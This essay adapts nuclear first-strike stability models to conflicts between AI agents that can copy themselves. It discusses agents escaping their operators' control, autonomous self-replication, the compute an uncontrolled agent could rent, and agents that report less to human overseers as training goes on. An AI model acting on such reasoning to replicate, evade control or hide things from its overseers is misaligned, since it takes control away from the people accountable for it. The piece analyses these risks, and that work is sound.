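# First-strike stability between AI agents whose forces can be copied

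## How first-strike models work

In nuclear strategy, first-strike stability is a condition in which neither of two armed opponents thinks the other has a reason to attack first in a crisis. During the Cold War, American analysts built small mathematical models to estimate how close the United States and the Soviet Union were to that condition. These models need only a few inputs, such as how many missiles each side owns and how often a warhead destroys its target. They produce an index that compares the cost of attacking with the cost of waiting.

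AI agents, meaning programs that pursue goals and act on their own, could one day face each other in a similar way, each able to harm the other and unsure whether the other is about to try. A program with enough hardware can run a thousand copies of itself, whereas nobody can duplicate a missile in a few minutes. It is unclear whether the nuclear calculation still works when the warheads, targets, kill probability, surviving force and retaliatory damage all stand for things made of software, computing hardware and network access. Nobody appears to have published a full translation. Attempting one requires knowing exactly what the nuclear version contains, because each of its variables rests on some physical fact about missiles.

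### Strikes and targets

A first strike is the opening attack, and a second strike is retaliation by whatever forces survive it. Strategists also sort attacks by target. A counterforce attack is aimed at the opponent's weapons, such as missiles in silos, bombers on runways and submarines in port. A countervalue attack is aimed at other things the opponent cares about, which in the American planning of the time included population, war industry and the national leadership.

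A counterforce first strike destroys the opponent's missiles before they can be launched, which weakens the retaliation the attacker suffers. If it weakens the retaliation a great deal, both sides know they would suffer much less by striking first than by striking second, which tempts each to go first.

### Why deterrence was too easy a test

Glenn Kent, a US Air Force lieutenant general who joined the research organisation RAND after retiring, developed a numerical measure of this idea with two research assistants, Randall DeValk and David Thaler. *Strategic Defenses and the Transition to Assured Survival* (Kent and DeValk, 1986) examined missile defences. *A Calculus of First-Strike Stability* (Kent, DeValk and Thaler, 1988) considered only offensive forces and compared how a side would fare by striking first with how it would fare by waiting. RAND's *First-Strike Stability* (1989) added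 the numerical index, and *First-Strike Stability and Strategic Defenses* (Kent and Thaler, 1990) extended the method to missile defences.

Until then, planners had usually judged American forces by whether they could deter an attack. They checked whether the United States could absorb a Soviet attack and still do "unacceptable damage" in return. If it could, Soviet leaders had more to lose from war than from peace, and planners considered the American force adequate.

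In a memoir that RAND published in 2008, Kent describes a nagging concern about this reasoning. It compares attacking with the status quo, which involves no losses, so almost any nuclear war looks like a terrible idea. But leaders in a deep crisis may not believe that the status quo can last. Their alternative to attacking is then waiting, and the expected loss from waiting is the loss from being struck first multiplied by the probability of being struck first. The deterrence test also did not consider that Soviet leaders might fear an American first strike, and a Soviet leadership that expects an attack is dangerous to Americans too. This is why Kent and colleagues call first-strike stability "a more relevant and demanding criterion than deterrence".

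In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958), the economist Thomas Schelling studied how fear alone might drive two sides towards war. Each side worries about an attack and knows that the other is worrying too, and these worries compound through a "multiplier" effect.

In *Stability*, a top-secret American government paper of October 1958, McRae, Lowry and Harrison let an attacker divide its force in any proportion between cities and weapons. The victim could then send everything it had left at the attacker's cities. They calculated the exchange with each side striking first and judged an attack tempting if it did critical damage to the enemy while the damage to the attacker stayed below its own critical level. Grotte (1980), in *Measuring Strategic Stability with Two-Strike Nuclear Exchange Models*, used exchange calculations to sort proposed changes in American and Soviet forces into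 stabilising and destabilising ones. Kent's group therefore did not invent the two-strike comparison, but their index has the advantage of changing smoothly as forces change. Under the 1958 thresholds, a few extra missiles can reverse the verdict when damage is close to the critical level.

Wilson (2019) argues in *Keynes Goes Nuclear* that the idea of stability came from macroeconomics, whereas many strategists and historians have treated it as following from the logic of nuclear weapons. In his account, Schelling, who had trained as a macroeconomic modeller, took the notion of a stable system from models of national income. Other strategists, above all Albert Wohlstetter, then applied the word to weapon deployments they already wanted. If Wilson is right, particular people made the index for a particular argument, and it may not measure what matters between opponents of another kind. That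 does not make the arithmetic wrong, but it is a reason to check every term before reusing the index.

First-strike stability covers only the risk that comes from the forces each side has and how exposed they are. Crises also get out of hand for other reasons, including stress, bad information and misread intentions, but Kent did not think anyone could put numbers on those.

### The exchange

The RAND calculations used long lists of real forces and had the attacker strike the most rewarding targets first. In 1997 Gregory Canavan of Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, wrote a series of notes that reduce the exchange to a few lines. *Costs of Strikes Between Vulnerable Missile Forces* (Canavan 1997) gives the two sides identical forces, which makes the model short enough to work by hand.

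Each side has M missiles, and each missile carries m warheads that can fly to separate targets. The total force is therefore mM warheads. The attacker fires all of them. It aims a share f at the enemy's missiles and the remaining share, 1 − f, at things of value. (The prose of Canavan's note sometimes uses f for the share aimed at value, but the equations need it to be the share aimed at missiles.) The first strike on value, F, is then

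F = (1 − f)mM

The rest of the warheads, fmM of them, spread evenly over the enemy's M missiles, so the average number of attacks on each missile is

r = fmM / M = fm

Each attack destroys its target with probability p, the kill probability. The target survives one attack with probability q = 1 − p. If the attacks are independent of each other, it survives two with probability q × q, three with q × q × q, and so on. The share of missiles that survive the whole attack is

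Q = q^r

Every surviving missile still has its m warheads, so the second strike, S, is

S = mMQ

The victim uses all of S against value targets. It has no reason to aim at the attacker's silos, because the attacker has already launched its missiles and missiles held in reserve count for nothing in the model.

The formula for Q is an approximation. When missiles receive an average of 2.1 attacks each, most receive two warheads and a few receive three. With p = 0.6, 15.0 percent of the missiles survive that mixture, while the formula gives 14.6 percent, so the error is small. The approximation gets worse when there are fewer warheads than targets, and Canavan intends it for large r.

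Canavan (1997), in *Limits on Linearity of Missile Allocation Optimization*, extends the model by adding N missiles that the attacker cannot hit, such as those on submarines at sea, with n warheads each. For two equal sides, the second strike becomes S = mMQ + nN. The attacker can push the first term towards zero by aiming more warheads at silos, but no choice of f changes the second term.

### From strikes to costs

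F and S are counts of warheads. To compare going first with going second, the model assigns a cost to each, assuming that each side wants to suffer little damage and remain able to inflict a lot.

The model estimates the damage to the side that strikes first as 1 − e^(−kS), where S is the number of warheads that arrive in the second strike and 1/k is roughly the number of value targets. With 1,000 targets, 100 arriving warheads destroy about 10 percent of them, 1,000 destroy 63 percent and 3,000 destroy 95 percent. Each additional warhead destroys less, as it would if warheads fell at random over the targets and some hit targets already destroyed. Kent's group drew curves of the same general shape from actual target lists. According to the RAND memoir, 2,000 weapons could damage 80 percent of American value but only about 55 percent of Soviet value, because American value was more concentrated.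 In the formula, that corresponds to about 1,240 targets for the United States and 2,500 for the Soviet Union.

The second cost is the damage that a side wanted to do and could not. For the first striker this is e^(−kF), which is close to 1 when F is tiny and close to 0 when F is huge. A weight L, the damage preference, says how much a side cares about hurting the other relative to protecting itself. The cost of striking first is then

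C1 = (1 − e^(−kS) + L e^(−kF)) / (1 + L)

The side that waits suffers the undiminished first strike F and can only answer with S. Its cost is the same expression with F and S swapped:

C2 = (1 − e^(−kF) + L e^(−kS)) / (1 + L)

The stability index is the ratio of the two:

I = C1 / C2

When I is near 1, striking first costs about as much as striking second, so it has almost no advantage. When I is near 0, the first striker avoids nearly all of the cost that the victim bears. Dividing by 1 + L keeps each cost between 0 and 1 and cancels out in the ratio. When forces are small and a side cares only about its own safety (L = 0), the index reduces to S/F, the size of the retaliation divided by the size of the attack that provoked it.

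The weighted sum is the weakest part of the model. It combines the harm a side suffers with the harm it fails to inflict on its enemy. These fall on different parties, and Canavan concedes that they are not formally a sound basis for anyone's decision. Canavan takes the sum from Kent and DeValk. Its advantage is simplicity, since the only difficulty is choosing the weight, L. Kent's group set L at 0.3, on the view that each side cares more about limiting its own losses than about harming the enemy. Canavan uses 0.5.

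Analysts derive an index from the two costs in several ways. Some use the difference C2 − C1, which generally gives results similar to the ratio. Others use C2 alone, as in the doctrine of mutual assured destruction, where safety rests on each side's certainty of ruin. Canavan reports that this measure disagrees strongly with the other two and leads to logical inconsistencies. When the sides are unequal, each has a different ratio, and both Kent's group and Canavan multiply the two ratios together. If two identical sides each have a ratio of 0.61, the product is 0.37, so readers comparing papers need to check which figure is reported. *First-Strike Stability in a Multipolar World* (Best and Bracken, 1995) extended the analysis to more than two sides.

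### One exchange worked by hand

In one example, each side has 1,000 missiles with three warheads each, the kill probability is 0.6, there are 1,000 value targets, and L = 0.5. The attacker aims 70 percent of its warheads at missiles.

The attacker has 3,000 warheads. It fires 900 at value targets, so F = 900, and 2,100 at the enemy's 1,000 missiles, so r = 2.1 warheads per missile. Each missile survives with probability 0.4^2.1, or about 0.146. That leaves about 146 missiles with three warheads each, so the second strike S is about 440 warheads.

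The second strike destroys 1 − e^(−0.44), or 35 percent, of the attacker's value. The attacker's own 900 warheads leave e^(−0.9), or 41 percent, of the enemy's value standing, and half of that counts as a cost. The attacker's cost, C1, is therefore (0.35 + 0.20) / 1.5 = 0.37. The victim loses 59 percent of its value and leaves 65 percent of the attacker's standing, so its cost, C2, is (0.59 + 0.32) / 1.5 = 0.61. Dividing the unrounded C1 by the unrounded C2 gives I of about 0.61, which matches C2 only by coincidence.

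Both sides are wrecked in this war, but the one that went first is wrecked a good deal less.

Nobody can measure L, but varying it from 0 to 1 in the same case only moves the index between 0.60 and 0.61. This agrees with Canavan's finding that L matters little for three-warhead missiles. The choice of f, the share of the attack aimed at the enemy's missiles, matters more at the extremes. C1 is 0.65 for an attacker that ignores those missiles and 0.45 for one that aims everything at them. C1 is lowest when f is between 0.7 and 0.8, where the curve is nearly flat. Canavan puts the minimum at 0.7.

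Kent's remark about the cost of waiting gives the index a second meaning. Suppose a side assigns peace a cost of zero and believes that, if it waits, the enemy will strike with probability P. Waiting then has an expected cost of P × C2 and striking now has a cost of C1, so striking has the lower expected cost whenever P is greater than C1/C2, which is the index. In the worked case, a planner who compared only these costs would need to be more than 61 percent sure of an incoming attack before striking first. With an index of 0.1, just over 10 percent would be enough. Schelling's spiral of fear starts more easily as this threshold drops, because each side can also work out how little suspicion would lead the other to strike.

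The threshold is only as reliable as the cost formulas behind it, which Canavan calls plausible but not unique. Kent's group normally used its index to rank alternative forces, and the RAND memoir warns against treating a single value as the truth about how stable a pair of forces is. The index also doesn't measure how bad a war would be. If both sides can destroy each other completely whoever strikes first, C1 and C2 are both about 1/(1 + L), which is 0.67 when L is 0.5, and their ratio is close to 1.

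### Warheads per missile

The best-known result of these models is about the number of warheads on each missile, m. The table varies only m and keeps every other input from the worked case, including the 70 percent split.

| Warheads per missile (m) | First strike on value (F) | Attacks per missile (r) | Second strike on value (S) | C1 | C2 | Index (I) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | 0.7 | 527 | 0.52 | 0.37 | 1.41 |
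| 2 | 600 | 1.4 | 555 | 0.47 | 0.49 | 0.95 |
| 3 | 900 | 2.1 | 438 | 0.37 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| 5 | 1,500 | 3.5 | 202 | 0.20 | 0.79 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 3,000 | 7.0 | 16 | 0.03 | 0.96 | 0.03 |

Ten warheads per missile was realistic. The memoir lists 308 SS-18 missiles among Soviet forces in 1983, and arms-control rules counted each as carrying ten warheads.

Both sides' arsenals grow tenfold from the top row to the bottom, but the number of warheads either side could retaliate with after an attack (the second-strike column) falls from about 530 to 16. This is because loading more warheads onto the same missiles gives the attacker more warheads without adding silos for it to hit.

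The arithmetic of a single shot explains why. A warhead aimed at a missile that carries m warheads destroys mp of them on average. Against three-warhead missiles with p = 0.6 that is 1.8 warheads for the price of one. Against single-warhead missiles it is 0.6, so the attacker disarms itself faster than it disarms its victim. An index above 1, as in the top row, means that a side following this attack plan would have done better to wait. (That row also has fewer attacks than targets, where the formula for Q is at its weakest. Counting properly, 58 percent of the missiles survive, where the formula gives 53 percent, and this pushes the index higher still.)

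Canavan found that with a fixed split, the index reaches 1 at about two warheads per missile. But a competent attacker would not keep to a fixed split. When Canavan let the attacker pick the split that minimises its own cost, the index reached 1 only at one warhead per missile. For single-warhead forces, the best plan aimed only about a quarter of the warheads at missiles.

Unlike the three-warhead case, this refinement depends on L. With L = 0.7, the equations reproduce Canavan's figure of a quarter, and the index is 0.88 at two warheads per missile and about 1.04 at one. With L = 0.5, the best share against single-warhead missiles is closer to half, and the index passes 1 just below two warheads. Stability improves as m falls in both cases, but the point at which the incentive to strike disappears depends on L, a preference that nobody can observe.

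The models assume that the attacker minimises its own cost instead of choosing the attack that is best for stability. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Optimization of stability index versus first strike cost* calculates that if both sides could trust each other to aim at missiles and spare value, the stability index for vulnerable missiles would rise by about 15 percent, but so would the first striker's cost. A side that has already decided to start a nuclear war has no obvious reason to accept that increase.

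The American Nuclear Posture Review of 2010 used the same reasoning when it advocated fewer warheads on each land-based missile, with the stated purpose of "reducing the incentives for either side to strike first" (quoted in Carnegie Endowment, 2013).

### Kill probability

Kill probability, p, also affects the index by changing how many warheads an attacker expects to destroy with each shot, which is mp. For 1,000 three-warhead missiles, Canavan finds an index of about 0.25 when p is high. As p falls, more missiles survive to retaliate, and the index reaches 1 at a p of about 0.4. Real values of p in the 1990s were probably between 0.6 and 0.8, where striking first gives an advantage.

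With the split held at 0.7 and L at 0.5, the equations give an index of 0.61 at p = 0.6, 0.42 at 0.7 and 0.29 at 0.8. The index therefore falls by about half across the range in which analysts were unsure of the true value of p. This seems to conflict, at least for these values of the split and L, with Canavan's claim that costs and indices do not depend strongly on p within that range.

For a nuclear warhead, p comes from three physical quantities: accuracy, explosive yield and the hardness of the target. Analysts measure accuracy as the radius of the circle around the aim point within which half of the warheads land, which they call the circular error probable, or CEP. Yield and hardness together fix a lethal radius R, the distance within which an explosion destroys that particular silo. R grows with the cube root of the yield, so a warhead eight times as powerful reaches only twice as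 far. The chance that the silo survives one warhead, in the version that Kent gives in the RAND memoir, is

q = 0.5^((R/CEP)²)

If a warhead's lethal radius equals its CEP, the silo has an even chance of surviving. A kill probability p of 0.6 requires a lethal radius about 15 percent larger than the CEP.

Because the ratio is squared, accuracy matters more than yield. Kent evaluated a proposal to upgrade the American Minuteman missile with a new guidance system and a new warhead. Reducing the CEP by a factor of 1.2 multiplied the exponent by 1.44. Raising the yield from 250 to 400 kilotons multiplied it by 1.37 and, by Kent's figures, cost about six times as much. The Air Force approved the guidance system and rejected the warhead.

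In the worked case, if both sides improve their accuracy by a factor of 1.2, p rises from 0.6 to about 0.73 and the stability index drops from 0.61 to 0.37, even though neither side adds warheads.

When several warheads are aimed at one silo, their exponents add, so two identical warheads have the same effect as one with twice the exponent. This is equivalent to Q = q^r, and it holds only if each warhead succeeds or fails independently of the others. Real shots can share a fault, such as a guidance error that throws every warhead from one missile off in the same direction. A 2000 technical report from the Naval Postgraduate School therefore treats independent and dependent shots as separate cases.

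If all the warheads sent at a given silo succeed or fail together, a second warhead adds nothing. Then 40 percent of the missiles survive the attack, instead of 15 percent under full independence, and the second strike in the worked case is 1,200 warheads instead of 440. The index rises from 0.61 to 1.21, which removes the reason to strike first. Real warheads would fall somewhere between this extreme and full independence.

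### What the arithmetic takes for granted

The model makes several assumptions that are so reasonable for missiles that the notes hardly mention them, but software may break each one. The first is that a weapon is spent when used, so every warhead aimed at a silo is one fewer for a city. A program, however, can attack one server and then go on to attack the next. The second is that forces can be counted. Missiles are large objects in silos or submarines, but a copy of a program is a file that may sit on any disk. The third is that losses are permanent, at least for the length of the war, but a deleted copy can be restored from any backup the attacker missed. The fourth is that shots are independent, so each extra one improves the odds. Identical copies of a program share the same flaws, so an attack that works on one may work on all of them.

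## What an AI agent's forces are made of

In Canavan's model, each side is a government with missiles that it owns and can count. With software, it isn't obvious who the sides are, or which of their possessions correspond to missiles.

### Who the sides could be

*Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* (Dubber and Lazar, 2025) argues that governments have strong reasons to build agents that plan and carry out cyberattacks on their own. Threatening an opponent's electricity, fuel and water gives a government leverage. Such an agent could also serve as a "cyber dead hand", a system that retaliates automatically if an attack kills a country's leaders or cuts them off from the network. Dubber and Lazar expect this to appeal most to smaller countries that cannot afford nuclear weapons. They found no public evidence that anyone had deployed such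 a fully autonomous agent.

An agent could also act for a company, such as by guarding its network and striking back at apparent attackers. Or it could act for nobody, because its operators have lost the ability to stop it. The last case worries Dubber and Lazar most. They point out that a rogue drone runs out of fuel and ammunition, while software needs neither. This slightly overstates the difference, since a program also stops when someone switches off the processors it runs on.

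In a first-strike model, a side is whoever decides when to attack. For an AI agent, that may be its operators, or the agent itself if the operators have delegated the decision or lost control.

### What an agent needs in order to act

*RepliBench*, a set of tests from Britain's AI Security Institute, breaks autonomous replication into four abilities. An agent must obtain its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), run them on new hardware, find the money or computing power to keep them running, and hold on to that hardware without coming back under human control.

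An agent that fights another agent needs weights and compute, meaning processors and the electricity to run them. It needs network access so its copies can reach other systems. It also needs working attack routes, which are ways into particular systems, such as an unrepaired flaw or a stolen password. If it runs as many copies, they need a way to divide the work and share what they find.

These needs can partly substitute for one another. An agent with plenty of compute but no attack routes can have its copies search for them, and an agent with little compute can still do harm if it has a good route, because a single copy may be enough to use it. Routes stop working as defenders repair flaws and change passwords, so an agent can't simply stockpile them as a government stockpiles warheads.

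### What copies and what does not

A model's weights are easy to copy. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026 for anyone to download, has 2.8 trillion parameters, the numbers that training sets. Hyperstack, a cloud company, measured the files at 1,561 gigabytes, which fit on one large disk and would take about 21 minutes to send over a connection of 10 gigabits per second. An agent's instructions and a description of a newly found flaw are both tiny by comparison, and either could reach thousands of copies of the agent in seconds.

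A stored copy is a set of weights on a disk. It does nothing until someone loads it onto processors, which makes it a running copy. Hyperstack ran Kimi K3 on 32 Nvidia H100 processors for $64 an hour, and the model was answering requests eleven minutes after the software started. A stored copy costs little to keep but is slow to start by the standards of software, and an agent that can't find the processors can't use it.

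Processors have to be manufactured. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks computing power, estimates that the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025, but even at that rate, an agent in a crisis lasting days has to make do with roughly the hardware that already exists. Five companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, held 71 percent of that hardware at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. Even OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of what they use. Unlike a government's missiles, which sit in its own silos, an agent's copies may well run in a data centre whose owner is not party to the conflict and can turn them off.

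Accounts and access that an agent has already gained don't multiply either, even though passwords are easy to copy. Ten thousand copies of the agent can log in with the same password, but they share one account, and all of them lose access when its owner changes the password.

An agent may also be able to do the copying itself. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) describes tests in which agents copied a model to another machine and started it there. They succeeded in up to 33 percent of attempts when the model was their own and up to 81 percent when it was a different one. However, the researchers had planted security flaws in the test machines, as Min reported for Euronews in *AI models can hack computers and self-replicate onto new machines*. The model that copied itself most often could run on a single processor, whereas one the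 size of Kimi K3 would first have to find a much larger machine.

### The ceiling on running copies

Since compute is the scarce ingredient, it sets a limit. Let K be the compute available to a side, and let κ (the Greek letter kappa) be the compute that one running copy needs. The largest number of running copies is then

N = K/κ

This is only a division, and the inputs below are illustrative. (Canavan also uses the letter N, for missiles that the attacker cannot hit, which is a different quantity.)

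For K, take the largest AI developer. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI was using the equivalent of 1,743,000 H100s in December 2025, with a 90 percent interval from 1,251,000 to 2,185,000. To get such a figure, as Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) explains, analysts divide the number of 8-bit calculations that a chip can perform by the number an H100 can, and then multiply by the number of chips. OpenAI doesn't run Kimi K3, but Kimi K3 is a very large model whose hardware needs are public. With Hyperstack's 32 H100s as κ,

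N = 1,743,000 / 32 ≈ 54,000

The interval for K alone stretches this from about 39,000 to 68,000.

The choice of processor matters as much. *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), from the developers of vLLM, a widely used program for running models, describes Kimi K3 as barely fitting on eight of Nvidia's newer B300 processors. Each B300 counts as about 2.3 H100s, so κ falls to about 18 and N rises to about 96,000. The two estimates differ because the H100-equivalent measures speed, while a model this big is limited by memory. A B300 has 268 gigabytes of usable memory, according to SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA B300*, compared with 80 for the H100s that Hyperstack used.

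One running copy can also act as many agents, because the processors that hold its weights can serve many sessions at once, each with its own task and its own record of what it has done so far. The setup guide in vLLM's *Kimi K3* lists tests on 16 processors running one to 56 simultaneous sessions. At 56 sessions per 16 processors, OpenAI's whole fleet could hold roughly 2.5 million sessions.

The agents would not all be fast. According to SemiAnalysis' *Running Kimi K3 on B300*, one B300 handles 7,855 tokens (word fragments) a second in total when each user gets 30 a second, but only 2,027 when each user gets 200. So a side can run many slow agents or far fewer fast ones, and it gets less total work out of the fast ones. Neither choice is obviously better in a crisis, where a few minutes might matter more than the amount of work done.

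Packing many sessions onto one running copy creates a weakness that Kent's group would have recognised. An attack that destroys the copy ends all 56 sessions, just as destroying a silo that holds a ten-warhead missile destroys all ten warheads.

In 2025, Epoch AI estimated how many tokens OpenAI's models produced in a day and divided that by the number a human worker would need for a day's work. The result was about 7 million "digital workers", with a range from 400,000 to 300 million. These are units of human work, so they are not comparable with sessions or running copies, but the wide range gives some idea of how much the total depends on what one counts.

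These figures all assume that a side uses everything it has. OpenAI split its compute in 2025 roughly evenly between research and serving customers, and an agent that took over the fleet would have to displace both. An agent that no one controls has whatever compute it can steal or rent. With a million dollars, it could run about 93 copies of Kimi K3 for a week at Hyperstack's price, provided that no one checked who was paying.

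### How large agent teams already are

In September 2026 OpenAI set groups of agents to work on the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. After nearly 100 agents solved a related problem about the Euler equations in about 50 hours, OpenAI moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes. The group that solved it had about 10,000 agents running at once, according to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), and the answer came about 88 hours after the first agents started.

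The agents were working on mathematics and had no opponent, but this does show that one owner can assign thousands of agents to one goal within days and reassign them when priorities change.

Ten thousand agents is also a small fraction of the number OpenAI could have run. OpenAI has not published the size of the model it used, but if it needed the same hardware as Kimi K3 and 56 agents shared each running copy, the 10,000 agents would have needed about 180 copies. That is less than half a percent of the compute OpenAI had in December 2025. The true share was probably higher, because that much hardware would cost only about $750,000 for 88 hours at $3 per processor per hour, the highest price SemiAnalysis lists for a B300. OpenAI executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). Even if the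 true share were ten times as high, most of OpenAI's compute would have been free for other work.

The agents in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes effort sent each other few messages relative to the amount of text they produced. OpenAI counted 2.7 million messages and about 130 billion output tokens, or about one message per 48,000 tokens. If all the messages came from the 10,000 agents in the winning group, each sent about three an hour. OpenAI's researchers spread ideas between groups by using a separate AI tool to gather the most useful findings, then prompting the groups with them.

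### Why N copies are worth less than N times one

The ceiling measures the number of copies rather than how much they can get done. *Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026) describes organisations in which one agent acts as chief executive and hires up to eight specialists, all running on the same weights. These organisations reached about the same average score as a single agent that used the same number of tokens, in a third of the calculated running time. Up to nine agents were therefore three times as fast as one. They helped most on work that divides easily and did not help on coding tests.

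This was a favourable case, because Zarov and colleagues had trained the model to work in teams. *SquidAgent* (Lin, Ye and colleagues, 2026) reports that parallel agents often finish later than one agent working alone, because each helper has to rediscover things the coordinating agent already knows and someone then has to reconcile pieces of work that don't fit together. Their system avoids some of this by splitting up work selectively, and it ran 2.6 times as fast as Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. In the experiments in *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026), efficiency per agent rose at first as the team grew and later fell. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) compared 260 configurations and found that coordination that doesn't suit the task makes performance worse.

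Copies of one model also tend to make the same mistakes. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, measured how many independent answers a team really produces, using a standard formula from statistics:

N_eff = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

Here ρ (rho) is the correlation between the agents' answers. If ρ is 0, every agent counts in full, and if ρ is 1, the whole team counts as one agent. For any fixed ρ in between, N_eff cannot exceed 1/ρ, however many agents join. When copies of a small open model debated their answers, the fitted ρ lay between 0.57 and 0.85, so teams of 30 gave the equivalent of 1.2 to 1.8 independent answers. The only change that got past this limit was mixing models from different families.

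The models were small and the tasks were exam questions, so we can't assume those values of ρ hold for cyberattacks. But under the formula, even a small correlation greatly reduces a large team's effective size. With a correlation of 0.01, a team of 10,000 would count as about 99.

The value of extra copies depends on what they are doing. If they already have a working route into thousands of separate sites, they can take one site each, and 10,000 copies are nearly as effective as 10,000 independent agents. If they are all looking for a way into one well-defended site, most of them will probably try the same things and fail in the same way, so the whole force may do little better than a small team.

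Teams of agents can also be less careful than single agents. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of a manager and eight coders at building a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a deadly reaction to infection. The instructions were to catch nearly all cases and keep costs low, but no program could do both. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the teams' programs caught a share of sepsis cases 59 percentage points lower than the single agents' programs did. For two weaker models the gap was five points or less, and on a second task, recommending news articles, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models.

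On the sepsis task, the researchers traced most of the gap to teams being less likely to test the finished program on real data, to notice that it was harming patients, or to try to fix it when they did notice. Each agent kept to its own part. Making one coder responsible for the safety of the whole system, and having the manager write down what safety required, reliably closed the gap.

These scores measure safety, not output, so they don't show that a team of attackers would do less damage. They may matter more for stability than for strength. If one agent in a team watching for an enemy strike raises a false alarm, and each agent assumes another will check it, the team could attack on evidence that a single agent would have questioned. Nobody has tested this. In a related finding, agents in Zarov and colleagues' safety tests nearly always refused to take harmful actions themselves, but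 in two of the three scenarios they reported less to human overseers as training went on. An owner who hears less from its agents is less able to call off a mistake.

### The translation, variable by variable

The table pairs each quantity in the nuclear model with its closest counterpart in an agent's forces. The pairings are only proposals. A site is any separate place that holds an agent's copies or compute, such as a server, a cloud account or a data centre.

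| Nuclear variable | Candidate software counterpart | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Side | An agent, together with whoever directs it | Nobody may direct it, and both sides may run the same model |
| Missiles (M) | Sites | An agent can add or abandon sites during a crisis, and outsiders can't count them |
| Warheads per missile (m) | Running copies at each site, with the sessions they carry | A copy still exists after it attacks and can attack again |
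| Total warheads (mM) | Running copies with a working attack route, at most K/κ | More copies do not bring more routes, and routes expire |
| Share aimed at missiles (f) | Share of attacks aimed at the opponent's sites | The same data centre may hold the opponent's copies and things of value |
| Kill probability (p) | Chance that one attack removes the opponent from a site | A stored copy elsewhere can replace the one that was lost |
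| Attacks per target (r) | Attacks per site | Identical copies may all fail for the same reason |
| Share that survives (Q) | Share of sites still working after the attack | One shared flaw could remove nearly all of them at once, and survivors can regrow |
| Missiles the attacker cannot hit | Unreachable share of sites (h) | A newly discovered flaw can open a site that was out of reach the day before |
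| First strike on value (F) | Attacks that land on systems the opponent depends on | One attack may disable thousands of systems or none |
| Second strike on value (S) | The same kind of attack, from copies that survived or restarted | It may come weeks later, and the victim may not know who sent it |
| Number of value targets (1/k) | Systems, data and money that a side wants to keep | An agent that no one controls may have little to lose |
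| Damage preference (L) | Weight on harming the opponent relative to protecting oneself | An agent and its operators may weigh this differently |

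## What replaces warheads

In the nuclear model, a side measures its strength by counting its warheads, aims each one at a target, and has one fewer after every shot. No single part of an AI agent's forces fills all three roles. Running copies are the easiest to count, attack attempts reach the targets, and an agent can lose working routes into its opponent's systems by attacking. Any of these could replace warheads in the equations, and the choice changes the results a good deal.

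### Copies, attempts and routes

Running copies seem like the natural replacement for warheads because compute limits how many an agent can have, but unlike a warhead, a copy survives its own attack. According to Just Security's *When AI Runs the Operations*, Anthropic reported in November 2025 that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its coding agent to automate 80 to 90 percent of a hacking campaign against roughly thirty targets. Attacking those targets did not weaken the agent. If copies are the warheads, attacking does not reduce an agent's force, which shrinks only when the opponent removes copies or compute.

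An attempt is one complete try by one copy to take over a site or damage a system, whether or not it works. It can take many steps. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) describes a test by Britain's AI Security Institute in which an attack on a simulated company network took 32 steps. Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed all of them in three of ten attempts, against a network with no active defenders. Like a shot, an attempt has one target and can't be taken back. But an agent has no stockpile of attempts. It makes them for as long as it runs, so their number depends on how long the attack lasts.

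Undisclosed software flaws, known as zero-days, get most of the attention as a way into an opponent's systems, but attackers also use stolen logins. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) cites Verizon figures showing that attackers exploited software flaws in 20 percent of breaches and abused login credentials in 22 percent. Many of those flaws were already public, and the victims had not installed the fix. An agent that guards its own sites well would install fixes quickly, so its opponent would have to rely on undisclosed flaws and stolen logins.

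An attacker who has found a flaw still needs an exploit, the code that turns the flaw into access. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) assesses finding flaws and building exploits separately. It found that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of trend at building exploits, but that its advantage at finding flaws was unclear.

Routes resemble warheads in that using one can destroy it, but they are hard to count the way warheads are counted. One route may open a single office network and another every server that runs a certain program, and any number of copies can use the same route at once. So no single quantity can replace warheads. Copies and time determine how much an agent can attack, and routes determine what it can get into and for how long.

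### Attacks per target becomes a rate

Suppose N copies each make a attempts a day, for t days, against M sites. The average number of attacks per site is then

r = N × a × t / M

This formula is an adaptation of Canavan's r, made for this translation, and the inputs that follow are illustrative. With 1,000 copies, 4 attempts a day, 5 days and 10,000 sites, r = 2, which is close to the 2.1 warheads per missile in the worked nuclear exchange. (N counts agents that make one attempt at a time, so a running copy that serves 56 sessions could count as 56.)

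In the nuclear case, a government that wants more attacks per target has to build more warheads before the war. An agent can keep attacking instead. Ten days of the same attack give r = 4, and ten times as many copies give r = 2 in half a day. More copies can't make the first attempt finish sooner, though, and at four attempts a day each attempt takes six hours.

Time helps the victim as well. After one day of the five-day attack, the attacker has made only 4,000 attempts, so at least 6,000 of the 10,000 sites have not faced one. The victim can disconnect those sites, repair them, or use them to strike back. If the victim shuts the attacker out after d days, and d is less than t, d replaces t in the formula. Shutting the attacker out after one day cuts r from 2 to 0.4.

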